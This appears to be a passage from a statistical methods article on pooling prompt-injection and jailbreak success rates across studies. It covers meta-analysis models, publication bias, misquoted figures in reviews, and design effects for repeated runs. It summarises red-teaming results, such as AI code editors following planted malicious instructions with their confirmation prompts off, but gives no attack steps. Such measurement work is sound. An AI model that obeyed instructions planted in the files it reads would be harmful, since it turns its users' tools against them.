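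Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*, compared these methods on five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal. The two-step random-effects method on log-odds gave 4.27 infections per 1,000 people (interval 1.29 to 14.01), while the mixed model gave 1.95 (interval 1.78 to 2.14). The two smallest studies each had fewer than 50 participants and one infection, and the normal approximation made their intervals much too narrow. These studies therefore seemed to contradict the larger ones. The apparent disagreement inflated the estimated between-study variance, which gave the small studies more weight. The mixed model estimated that variance as zero.

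The mixed model estimated less variation than the two-step method in that example but estimates more for papers A to E, so neither method is consistently more cautious. The mixed model is better justified when some counts are small, but it doesn't solve the problem of having few papers. Lin and Xu warn that with fewer than about ten studies or events, the calculation may fail to converge. They add that a two-step method may still produce an estimate in that case, but it could be badly biased. An analyst with five papers should run both methods and report any disagreement.

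### The double arcsine transformation

The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation is a popular alternative to log-odds because it can handle zeros without a correction:

$$\theta_i=\frac12\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x_i}{n_i+1}}+\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x_i+1}{n_i+1}}\right).$$

The variance of the Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation is approximately $1/(4n_i+2)$, which depends only on the sample size $n_i$, so a paper's weight doesn't depend on its success rate. For this reason, Barker and colleagues called it the preferred transformation in their 2021 guide. Lin and Xu found that its use had grown over the previous two decades.

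Converting the pooled value back to a percentage is a problem because the reverse formula requires a sample size, which a pooled result doesn't have. Analysts usually use the harmonic mean of the papers' sample sizes, which is the number of papers divided by the sum of $1/n_i$ and is dominated by the papers with the smallest samples.

The five hepatitis studies ranged from 29 people to more than 200,000, and the harmonic mean of their sample sizes was 85. Using that mean, Schwarzer and colleagues got a pooled rate of 0.00 infections per 1,000, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.00. All five studies had found infections, so the pooled rate was lower than the rate in any of them. The geometric mean gave 1.59 per 1,000 and the arithmetic mean gave 1.96, with no clear reason to prefer one over the other.

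Doi and Xu (2021) defended the method in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions*, arguing that its critics hadn't fully investigated other ways of converting the result back and had overlooked one that Doi and colleagues published in 2013. They reanalysed the same five studies, ran a simulation, and concluded that the transformation remained a valuable option. If the only problem was using the harmonic mean as the sample size when converting back, a better choice of sample size would fix it.

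Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, replied that the fault occurs earlier, in the transformation itself, which puts papers with different sample sizes on different scales. In the hepatitis data, one study found 32 cases among 16,557 people (0.193%) and another found 1 among 676 (0.148%). Their transformed values are 0.0443 and 0.0464, so the study with the lower rate gets the higher value. When Röver and Friede pooled these two studies and converted back with the 2013 method, they got 0.194%, slightly above both. They also describe four studies with sample sizes from 10 to 10,000 and rates of exactly 10%, for which the pooled interval can exclude 10% when the harmonic mean is used.

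This seems to settle the dispute against the double arcsine. A better reverse formula may hide the problem in a particular dataset, but it can't restore the order of the proportions once the first transformation has changed it. The metafor documentation, whose worked example uses the method, now strongly advises against it for meta-analysis. Pooling attack papers carries some risk of this problem because one paper may report 40 trials and another several thousand.

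The ordinary arcsine transformation, $\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p_i}$ with variance $1/(4n_i)$, also handles zeros and doesn't have this defect. Schwarzer and colleagues consider it the best of the two-step methods, though they recommend the mixed model overall. Arcsine results are hard to interpret until they are converted back to proportions, and Lin and Xu note that the transformation's limited range conflicts with the assumption that true values follow a normal distribution.

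### Fixed weights and the stratified Wilson interval

Sometimes an analyst knows in advance how much each paper should count. Suppose papers A to E each tested a different model, and a company wants the average success rate with each model counted equally. That average is 37.6%, and its only uncertainty comes from sampling within each paper.

Yan and Su (2010), in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, provide an interval for this kind of average. It calculates a Wilson interval for each group, or stratum, and takes the weighted average of the lower limits and of the upper limits. Averaging the ordinary 95% limits would make the result too wide, since the errors in separate groups partly cancel, so the method first replaces $z$ with a smaller number:

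$$z_s=z\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2s_i^2}}{\sum\lambda_is_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the fixed weight of group $i$ and $s_i$ is the standard error of its rate. With equal weights for papers A to E, $z_s$ is 1.01 and the interval is 35.0% to 40.6%.

This interval is slightly narrower than the one from the added counts, but it doesn't assume that the papers share one true rate. It is valid for the average over these five papers, not for the rate in a sixth. The R function *ci_prop_wilson_strata* calculates it and accepts the weights as an input. If the user doesn't supply any, the function chooses weights that make the interval short, which is a poor basis for averaging papers that differ this much.

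| Method | Pooled rate | 95% interval | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added counts, Wilson | 36.2% | 33.1% to 39.3% | One rate shared by all papers |
| Log-odds, common-effect | 38.0% | 34.5% to 41.6% | One rate shared by all papers |
| Stratified Wilson, equal weights | 37.6% | 35.0% to 40.6% | Average of these five papers |
| Log-odds, DerSimonian–Laird | 35.1% | 15.0% to 62.5% | Median over comparable papers |
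| The same with Hartung–Knapp | 35.1% | 3.2% to 89.7% | Median over comparable papers |
| Log-odds, Paule–Mandel with Hartung–Knapp | 30.1% | 2.0% to 89.9% | Median over comparable papers |
| Arcsine, DerSimonian–Laird | 32.1% | 9.2% to 60.9% | Median over comparable papers |
| Binomial mixed model | about 25% | roughly 3% to 77% | Median over comparable papers |

All eight methods also assume that the papers are independent of one another, which is doubtful if they used the same prompts.

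### Where Wilson intervals belong

A forest plot shows each paper on its own row, with a point for its observed rate and a line for its interval, and puts the pooled result at the bottom. The Wilson interval is well suited to those rows. Each row still needs a separately calculated interval when a mixed model supplies the pooled result, because such models don't produce one for each paper's observed rate.

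Dividing each interval's width by 3.92 to get a standard error, then using it to weight the papers, gives badly distorted weights on the percentage scale. Paper E's interval, from 0% to 8.8%, is much narrower than paper B's, from 53.1% to 66.5%, because E's rate is close to zero. E would therefore get more than twice B's weight, although it has a fifth as many trials, and the weighted average of the five rates would fall to about 26%.

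The counts that produced the Wilson intervals can go straight into a pooling model, so there is no reason to work from the limits. Converting the limits to log-odds first works better for papers A to D, because the limits are then equally far from the observed log-odds, but E's lower limit of 0% becomes minus infinity.

For papers A to E, the rows of the forest plot are more informative than the pooled summary below them. They show that the attack nearly always worked in one setting and never worked in another. The next step should be to find out how those settings differed.

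### Selective publication

Every pooling model uses only the results that teams write up, which can bias the pooled rate. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 30%, many teams test it on 50 prompts each, and only teams that observe at least 40% write a paper. The published rates would average about 42%. They would also vary little, so $I^2$ would be low, and adding more papers would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

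In medicine, analysts look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster around the mean, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. A gap on one side suggests that small studies with unwelcome results went unpublished. Egger's test formally checks for this asymmetry.

These tools mislead for proportions because a proportion's standard error depends on the proportion itself. Take four papers that each ran 100 trials:

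| Observed rate | Standard error, percentage points | Standard error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.25 |

When the rates are plotted as percentages, the higher ones have larger standard errors, so less precise studies appear to exaggerate the attack's success. The pattern reverses on the log-odds scale, where the lower rates have larger standard errors. Neither pattern is due to publication bias, and all four papers have the same sample size.

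Plotting the rates against sample size removes this artefact but leaves a harder problem. Barker and colleagues point out that the tests assume positive results are published more often, but nobody has defined a positive result for a single proportion. In research on attacks, there is plausibly pressure to report both high and low rates, depending on whether a team has invented an attack or a defence. Barker and colleagues advise against using funnel plots and Egger's test for proportions and recommend assessing publication bias by judgement.

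One way to do that is to record whether each paper proposes the attack, proposes a defence against it or only tests it, and then compare the rates of the three groups. If papers that propose an attack report much higher rates than independent tests under similar conditions, the pooled rate is probably too high. No such check can cover unpublished results. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, note that published attacks may be a biased sample because skilled attackers may never disclose their successful attacks.

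### A published "meta-analysis" of 78 studies

Maloyan and Namiot review prompt injection against AI assistants that write and run code. They write in their abstract that "our meta-analysis synthesizes findings from 78 recent studies" and that success rates against state-of-the-art defences exceed 85% when the attacker adapts to the defence. A reader could reasonably expect a pooled estimate from the 78 studies.

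The review contains no such estimate, and it has no pooling model, confidence intervals or measure of variation between studies. It kept 78 of the 183 papers its search found, but according to its methods section, the success rates come "primarily" from three sources: a benchmark called MCPSecBench, a report on vulnerabilities in coding tools, and a paper by Nasr and colleagues that tested defences against adaptive attacks.

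The review's table of adaptive attacks lists success rates of 93%, 91%, 89%, 85%, 82% and 78% against six defences, all from one paper by Nasr and colleagues. The average is 86%, but only three rates exceed 85%. The table doesn't give sample sizes, so readers can't calculate intervals or weights from it. Results from a single paper also can't be used to estimate how much results vary between papers.

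In MCPSecBench, more than 85% of the attacks compromised at least one of the platforms tested. This is a share of attack types, whereas the figures from Nasr and colleagues are success rates against particular defences. The MCPSecBench figure therefore doesn't support the earlier 85%, and averaging the two would have no clear meaning.

The review is open about its sources and accurately describes itself as a systematization of knowledge, a common name in computer security for a structured survey. The number 78 measures how much literature it surveyed, not how much evidence supports the 85%.

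Another range attributed to a meta-analysis has a single source. *Prompt injection explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites "a meta-analysis of 78 studies" for success rates of 66.9% to 84.1% in agents that execute commands automatically. That range doesn't appear in Maloyan and Namiot's review. The page later refers to "the MDPI meta-analysis", named after the academic publisher, so it may be citing a different review.

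*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates from 66.9% to 84.1% across five programming scenarios, all from a single experiment on AI code editors. The researchers wrote 314 malicious instructions and tested them in these scenarios with one editor, Cursor, in its automatic mode. They ran each test once.

The range gives the minimum and maximum of five observed rates, and it isn't a confidence interval or a prediction interval. The lowest and highest rates correspond to 210 and 264 successes out of 314, with Wilson intervals of 61.5% to 71.9% and 79.6% to 87.7%. Sampling error alone would extend the range at both ends. All five scenarios used the same instructions, so they are not five independent studies.

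The range also leaves out the other products in the same experiment. In one scenario, Liu and colleagues tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with two models each. The rates were 69.1% and 76.8% for Cursor, and 52.2% and 41.1% for Copilot. A range of success rates for "agent systems" should therefore have started at 41.1%. The researchers had also switched off the editors' confirmation prompts, and the products date from mid-2025.

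Maloyan and Namiot also cite this experiment, but report success rates of 84% for data exfiltration, the highest of any category, and 41% for persistence, the lowest. Liu and colleagues' own table lists 55.6% for exfiltration, the lowest of any category, and 62.7% for persistence. The 84% and 41% match the highest and lowest overall rates for any scenario or product, so someone may have mislabeled them, unless an earlier version of the study had different figures. An analyst who took these rates from the review would have entered two wrong numbers into the pooling model, and none of the statistics in this section would have revealed the error.

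## What the independent Bernoulli assumption requires

The binomial variance $np(1-p)$ assumes that every trial has the same probability of success and that the trials are independent, so one outcome gives no information about another. Experiments in attack papers often violate both conditions. Unequal probabilities alone make the number of successes vary less than the binomial formula predicts, while trials that tend to succeed or fail together make it vary more.

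### Unequal success probabilities

Suppose prompt $i$ has its own fixed success probability $p_i$, and a researcher runs each of $n$ prompts once, independently. The number of successes $X$ then follows the Poisson binomial distribution. Each trial has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the variances of independent trials add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\sum p_i(1-p_i)=\sum p_i-\sum p_i^2.$$

If $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, the first sum is $n\bar p$ and the second is $n\bar p^2+\sum(p_i-\bar p)^2$. The variance is therefore

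$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=n\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first term is the binomial variance for the average probability. The second subtracts a sum of squares, so the result never exceeds the binomial variance and equals it only if all the probabilities are the same.

Small differences in success probability between prompts hardly change the standard deviation of the number of successes. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions modelled on finance exams, uses the Poisson binomial distribution to calculate how well a model would do by guessing. In one set of 372 hard questions, 241 have three options and 131 have four, so a guess is right with probability 1/3 or 1/4. The number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of 8.84, compared with 8.87 under the binomial formula.

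Large differences between the prompts' success probabilities can remove the variance altogether. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 50 of 100 prompts and never on the other 50. Each $p_i$ is 0.5 away from the average, so the formula subtracts $100\times0.25=25$ from a binomial variance of 25, leaving zero. Every rerun on these prompts gives exactly 50%, but the Wilson interval for 50 successes in 100 attempts is 40.4% to 59.6%.

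A smaller variance doesn't guarantee full coverage. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) points out that the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is "not completely robust" to unequal probabilities. Suppose 99 of 100 prompts never succeed and the last one succeeds just under 5.13% of the time. The average success rate is then just below 0.0513%, the interval's lower limit after one success, so the interval misses the true average in about 5.13% of studies instead of 5%.

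Unequal probabilities also slightly worsen the Wilson interval's poor coverage near zero. If only one of 40 prompts can ever succeed, coverage for average rates just below 0.44% falls from about 84% to 82%. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) offers a one-sided interval that remains valid when the probabilities differ and still needs only the numbers of successes and trials and the confidence level. For most attack papers, though, unequal probabilities are not a reason to abandon the Wilson interval.

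### A fixed benchmark and a population of prompts

Whether the interval of 40.4% to 59.6% is too wide depends on what the researcher wants to know. Two different quantities could be "the" success rate:

$$\theta_B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu=\mathrm{E}[p].$$

The first, the benchmark rate, is the average success probability over the $n$ prompts in the benchmark. It is uncertain only because the model's responses are partly random, so enough reruns would determine it exactly. The second, the population rate, is the same average over all the prompts the benchmark was drawn from. Rerunning the benchmark can't determine this rate, because a different sample of prompts might succeed more or less often.

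In the extreme example, the benchmark rate is exactly 50% and any interval around it is too wide. But if the prompts are a random sample, another sample of 100 might contain 43 or 56 vulnerable prompts. The number of vulnerable prompts in a sample follows a binomial distribution, so the Wilson interval is right for the population rate.

The same reasoning applies to any mixture of success probabilities. Before a prompt is drawn at random, nobody knows how hard it will be, so every trial has the same chance of success, the population average $\mu$. Random sampling therefore satisfies the equal-probability condition even when some prompts are much harder than others. If the draws are also independent and each prompt is run once, $X$ is exactly binomial with parameters $n$ and $\mu$.

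*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks in general, calling the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt n$, is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

### Variance between prompts and within prompts

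Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts that correspond to these two sources of uncertainty. The score on question $i$ is $s_i=x_i+\epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get on that question over many runs and $\epsilon_i$ is the random deviation in one run, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the questions are independent draws from a population, the average score $\hat\mu$ has variance

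$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance between prompts, which comes from the choice of prompts. $\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the average variance within prompts, which comes from the randomness of the responses. For attack success rates, $x_i$ is the success probability $p_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Uncertainty about the population rate includes both variances, while uncertainty about the benchmark rate includes only the within-prompt variance.

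In Miller's example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. For 100 prompts run once each, the table compares this case with three others that have the same average success probability.

| Success probabilities of the prompts | Variance between | Variance within | Standard error, benchmark rate | Standard error, population rate |
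|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Half 40%, half 60% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 4.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 points | 5.0 points |

The two parts always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 here. A paper that runs each prompt once and reports only a 50% success rate could therefore belong in any row. The Wilson interval is still usable for the benchmark rate, but it may be much wider than necessary.

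A paper that repeats the whole benchmark and reports the standard deviation between runs lets readers estimate how much success rates vary between prompts. Suppose it has 100 prompts, an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs. If responses to different prompts are independent, the variance within prompts is about $100\times0.02^2=0.04$, which leaves 0.21 of the total variance of 0.25 between prompts. Three or four runs are too few to rule out the top row of the table, where the true standard deviation between runs is five points. If that were the true value, an observed standard deviation of two points or less would occur about 15% of the time with three runs and 8% with four. With ten runs, it would occur less than 1% of the time.

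Lowering the temperature moves a benchmark towards the bottom row. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely next word. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with one-word answers, this rounds each question's probability of a correct answer to 0 or 1. Probabilities that were spread evenly between 0 and 1 become half zeros and half ones, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Rounding can also change the average. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average would rise from 67% to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the noise.

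Commercial models can still vary a little at temperature 0. Epstein (2026) ran one model twice under identical conditions on *AusClinBench*, a test of language models on Australian clinical rules, and the two runs agreed on 276 of 284 results. If a question has success probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The disagreement rate of 2.8% therefore implies a variance within questions of at most about 0.014. That is less than a sixth of the total variance for any accuracy between 50% and 90%, so most of the variance is between questions. This result comes from one model on medical questions, and attack benchmarks may differ.

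The split can also vary between tasks with the same average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which the NIST page summarises, estimates it with mixed models, which give each question its own difficulty. According to NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. They answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions. Fitting a mixed model requires the result for each question, which attack papers rarely publish.

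### Which question a pooled rate has to answer

If an average over past studies is meant only to record what happened on the benchmarks those papers used, it concerns the benchmark rates, and intervals based on the binomial variance are too wide. But when readers see that an attack "works 40% of the time", they usually take this as a claim about requests that nobody has tested, and therefore about a population.

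A forecast for a new test nearly always concerns the population rate, because the new test will use new prompts. If a laboratory plans to run the same benchmark on a new model, the prompts stay fixed but their success probabilities change. The variance between and within prompts for the old models doesn't cover this change, so the forecast also needs an estimate of how much results vary from model to model. Lin and colleagues similarly describe their 17 language models as a deliberately broad panel and not a random sample. Their intervals cover uncertainty about questions, but not about how future models will perform.

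A comparison can concern success rates on the benchmark itself or in the population of prompts it samples. Suppose attack A succeeds on 55 of 100 prompts and attack B on 50 of the same 100, with A alone succeeding on 15 and B alone on 10. If every rerun would give the same outcomes, A is certainly five points better on this benchmark. But if the prompts are a random sample, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points and its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +15 points, so B could easily be the better attack in the population. NIST likewise notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

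Epstein's main result shows how the choice can affect a verdict. Epstein tested whether the leading model meets a 95% standard. It answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with a Wilson interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. Because the interval includes 95%, Epstein left the verdict open and calculated that, at the same score, about 350 questions would put the whole interval below the standard.

But suppose a regulator adopted these 137 questions as a fixed exam. If the leading model's results varied between runs about as little as those of the model Epstein ran twice, we would know its benchmark rate to within two or three points. Most or all of that range is below 95%, so the model would probably fail. More runs of the same questions would reduce any remaining doubt, whereas reducing doubt about the population rate requires more questions.

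### Chosen prompts and the random-sampling objection

Everything above about the population rate assumes that the prompts are a random sample, but researchers usually write or select them, as they did for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The coverage of a 95% interval is defined over repeated samples. If no random procedure produced the first sample, it is unclear what a second one would be, so the "95%" has no defined meaning.

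One can defend the interval by assuming a hypothetical sampling model. Miller explicitly asks the reader to suppose that the questions came from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". For a hand-written benchmark, that population might be all the prompts the same team would have written if it had continued in the same way. The interval then describes how much the success rate would vary between sets of prompts drawn from that population.

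Two benchmark papers from 2026 state this condition. Epstein explains that the Wilson intervals treat the questions as draws from the precise, checkable rules that "this author would write", not from clinical practice. Lin and colleagues sorted their 10,198 questions into three levels of difficulty and found that 14.09% were hard, with a Wilson interval of 13.43% to 14.78%. They point out that the number of hard questions in the dataset is fixed and has no sampling error, so the interval is meaningful only if the questions are imagined as a sample.

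This reply gives the interval a meaning, but the interval may describe a population that nobody cares about. Epstein acknowledges that the questions over-represent rules that are easy to get wrong, and that 37% of them concern medical billing. Average accuracy ranged from 56.0% on rules for subsidised medicines to 87.6% on immunisation and screening. A different mix of topics could therefore have moved the overall score by more than the half-width of a typical model's Wilson interval, which is about seven points. The same is true of attack success rates if some types of harmful request succeed much more often than others. A larger benchmark with the same mix would only narrow the interval around the same skewed rate.

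The hypothetical model can also make the interval too wide. Suppose a team always writes 50 prompts on each of two topics, and the attack's average success rate is 30% on one and 70% on the other. A new set from this team would have the same balance of topics, so the difference between topics wouldn't add to the variation between sets. The standard error would be 4.6 points, while the binomial formula gives 5.0.

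When the population really exists, researchers can check the interval. Lin and colleagues audited 30 questions from each level of difficulty to see how many lacked a table or passage needed to answer them. They later classified all 10,198 questions with a labelling procedure calibrated on the audited ones, and rechecked every hard question by hand.

| Difficulty | Incomplete in the audit | 95% Wilson interval | Incomplete in the full set |
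|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 30 | 0.6% to 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Medium | 5 of 30 | 7.3% to 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Hard | 17 of 30 | 39.2% to 72.6% | 74.1% |

Two of the three intervals exclude the figure for the full set, which would be unlikely if sampling error were the only source of disagreement. Either the audited questions weren't representative of their groups, or the later classification used a stricter standard. A Wilson interval doesn't account for either problem, and a hand-picked benchmark usually has no full set to check the interval against.

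An analyst who pools attack success rates can reasonably use Wilson intervals after naming the imagined population ("prompts like those in these benchmarks"), as long as the analyst doesn't present it as the requests real attackers make. The imagined draws must also be independent. Lin and colleagues note that some of their questions share a case description, so the outcomes for those questions resemble one another and call for clustered standard errors.

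Repeated runs of one prompt cause a similar problem. They can be independent trials with the same success probability $p_i$ when estimating the benchmark rate, but they are correlated when estimating the population rate, because drawing an easy prompt makes all of its runs more likely to succeed. The design effect measures how much this correlation increases the variance.

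## Repeated runs of the same prompt

Suppose a paper reports 500 successes in 1,000 trials, from ten runs of each of 100 prompts. The 95% Wilson interval is 46.9% to 53.1%. If runs of the same prompt tend to have the same outcome, this interval is too narrow for the population rate. How much too narrow depends on the design effect, which is the true variance of the observed rate divided by the variance that independent trials would give.

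### Deriving the design effect

Suppose we draw $n$ prompts at random from a population with an average success probability of $\mu$ and run each one $r$ times. Every outcome is 0 or 1 and has variance $\sigma^2=\mu(1-\mu)$. Two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the intracluster correlation, so their covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$. Runs of different prompts are independent.

The variance of one prompt's number of successes is the sum of $r$ variances and $r(r-1)$ covariances:

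$$r\sigma^2+r(r-1)\rho\sigma^2=r\sigma^2\left[1+(r-1)\rho\right].$$

Adding this up over $n$ independent prompts and dividing by $(nr)^2$ gives the variance of the observed rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nr}\left[1+(r-1)\rho\right].$$

The fraction is the binomial variance for $nr$ independent trials, so the bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size:

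$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nr}{1+(r-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 prompts, ten runs each and $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$. The 1,000 trials therefore provide as much information as about 182 independent ones. The standard error at a rate of 50% is 3.7 percentage points instead of 1.6, and the Wilson interval for 182 trials is 42.8% to 57.2%.

Given a prompt's success probability $p_i$, its runs are independent, so their covariance is simply the variance of $p_i$ across prompts:

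$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the between-prompt share of the total variance. If every prompt succeeds half the time, $\rho$ is 0 and the effective sample size is the full 1,000 trials. If half the prompts always succeed and the other half never do, $\rho$ is 1, the design effect is 10, and the effective sample size is 100. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, $\rho$ is 1/3 and the effective sample size is 250.

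Two runs per prompt are enough for a rough estimate of $\rho$. The two runs on prompt $i$ have different outcomes with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which averages $2\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$ over the population. If an attack succeeds half the time and the outcomes differ on 25 of 100 prompts, the estimate of $\rho$ is $1-0.25/0.5=0.5$.

The design effect applies only when a paper counts every run as a trial, not when it scores each prompt once after several tries.

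### Why extra runs stop helping

As $r$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $n/\rho$ but never exceeds it. With 100 prompts and $\rho=0.5$, the limit is 200, and ten runs per prompt already give about 182.

The benchmark rate, which concerns only these 100 prompts, behaves differently. Its variance is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/(nr)$, which shrinks towards zero as the runs accumulate.

| Runs per prompt | Trials | Effective sample size | Standard error, population rate | Standard error, benchmark rate |
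|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 200 | 133 | 4.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 500 | 167 | 3.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 3.6 points | 0.4 points |

Running the same prompts more times can't show whether the researchers happened to draw unusually easy ones. The binomial standard error for 1,000 trials, 1.6 points, understates the uncertainty in the population rate and overstates it in the benchmark rate, so the plain Wilson interval is the wrong width for both.

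A researcher who can run 1,000 trials and wants to estimate the population rate should use 1,000 different prompts once each, if that many exist. Matching that precision with ten runs per prompt would take 550 prompts and 5,500 trials.

### Evidence on the size of ρ

Direct measurements of $\rho$ are rare. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated it for several language models on a coding benchmark and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. However many times each task is rerun, 100 coding tasks are equivalent to at most 169 independent trials at $\rho = 0.59$ and at most 105 at $\rho = 0.95$. These values apply to similar protocols at the same temperature.

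Epstein's two runs on Australian clinical rules disagreed on 2.8% of results, which implies a $\rho$ above 0.84 for any accuracy between 50% and 90%. Responses to the same prompt may vary more on creative tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total variance to differences among one model's responses to the same prompt. The remaining 66% to 89% includes differences between models as well as prompts, so it isn't an estimate of $\rho$ for a single model.

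The best evidence on attacks comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They tried attacks many times on each of 159 harmful requests and described the requests' success probabilities with a Beta distribution. This is a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the formula for $\rho$ reduces to

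$$\rho=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

Feng and colleagues report that common attacks often have $\alpha$ below 1 and $\beta$ below 2, which puts $\rho$ above 0.25. They treated each try as a fresh draw of the attack text, the response and the judge's verdict. Runs that reuse one attack text have more in common, so their $\rho$ should be at least as high.

Across these studies, plausible values of the intraclass correlation run from about 0.25 to 0.95. Running each of 100 prompts ten times would then be equivalent to about 308 independent trials at the low end of that range and 105 at the high end, far fewer than the 1,000 actual runs.

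### Correlation on the log-odds scale

Some papers fit a mixed model and report variances on the log-odds scale. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 726 prompts meant to draw harmful responses. They sent the prompts to four models, and 17 annotators made 47,408 ratings of the 2,904 responses. Their model of attack success has a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants.

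A logistic model doesn't estimate a separate residual variance. One can instead imagine that each trial has a hidden score, made up of its log-odds plus random noise, and succeeds if the score is above zero. The noise follows the standard logistic distribution, whose variance is $\pi^2/3\approx3.29$. The prompt's share of the total is therefore

$$\frac{3.67}{3.67+0.43+3.29}\approx0.50.$$

This share doesn't estimate $\rho$ for repeated runs, because Van Doren and Ford collected only one response per model to each prompt and had several annotators rate it. Repeated runs could also produce different responses, and the share doesn't capture that variation.

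Even with true repeated runs, 0.50 would be too high for the design effect formula. That figure is the correlation between hidden scores, but the formula needs the correlation between binary outcomes. Two similar scores can fall on opposite sides of zero, so the outcomes are less correlated than the scores.

If the prompts' log-odds follow a normal distribution with a variance of 3.29, the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.50. Numerical integration then gives an outcome correlation of 0.36 when the average success rate is 50% and about 0.25 when it is 10%. At the 10% rate, a prompt that has succeeded once succeeds on the next run only about a third of the time. For ten runs, the design effect is about 4.2 at the 50% rate and 3.3 at the 10% rate, whereas using 0.50 as the outcome correlation would give 5.5.

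### Intervals that resample whole clusters

Researchers who have the individual outcomes can avoid estimating $\rho$ by using a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single outcomes. The resulting interval accounts for the correlation within clusters.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested how four language models reason about opponents in strategic games. They ran 20 repetitions for each model in every combination of game, opponent level and experimental condition. The cluster bootstrap intervals for the four models' accuracy rates were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. The bootstrap interval for all the models pooled was 7.6 times as wide as the Wilson interval.

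The design effect is roughly the square of the width ratio, so a ratio of 4.1 implies a design effect of about 17. With 20 trials per cluster, that gives a $\rho$ of about 0.83. The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, which probably made the repetitions more alike.

With 20 trials per cluster, the ratio can't exceed $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. A ratio of 7.6 makes sense only if each cluster in the pooled analysis contained the trials of all four models, 80 in total, which would make $\rho$ about 0.72. In the formula, the ratio depends on the number of trials *per cluster*, although Zhang and Sarkar attribute the larger ratio to the number of clusters in the pooled sample. The researchers also chose a fixed grid of games and levels, so the wide intervals are better suited to a claim about similar games than to a claim about these particular ones.

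Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), researchers at a marketing firm, reached a similar conclusion in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, where they measured how often AI assistants mention particular brands in response to repeated product queries. They warn that Wilson intervals over individual observations are too narrow when observations cluster within prompts. For one part of the study, with 50 prompts and 15 runs each, they resampled the prompts instead.

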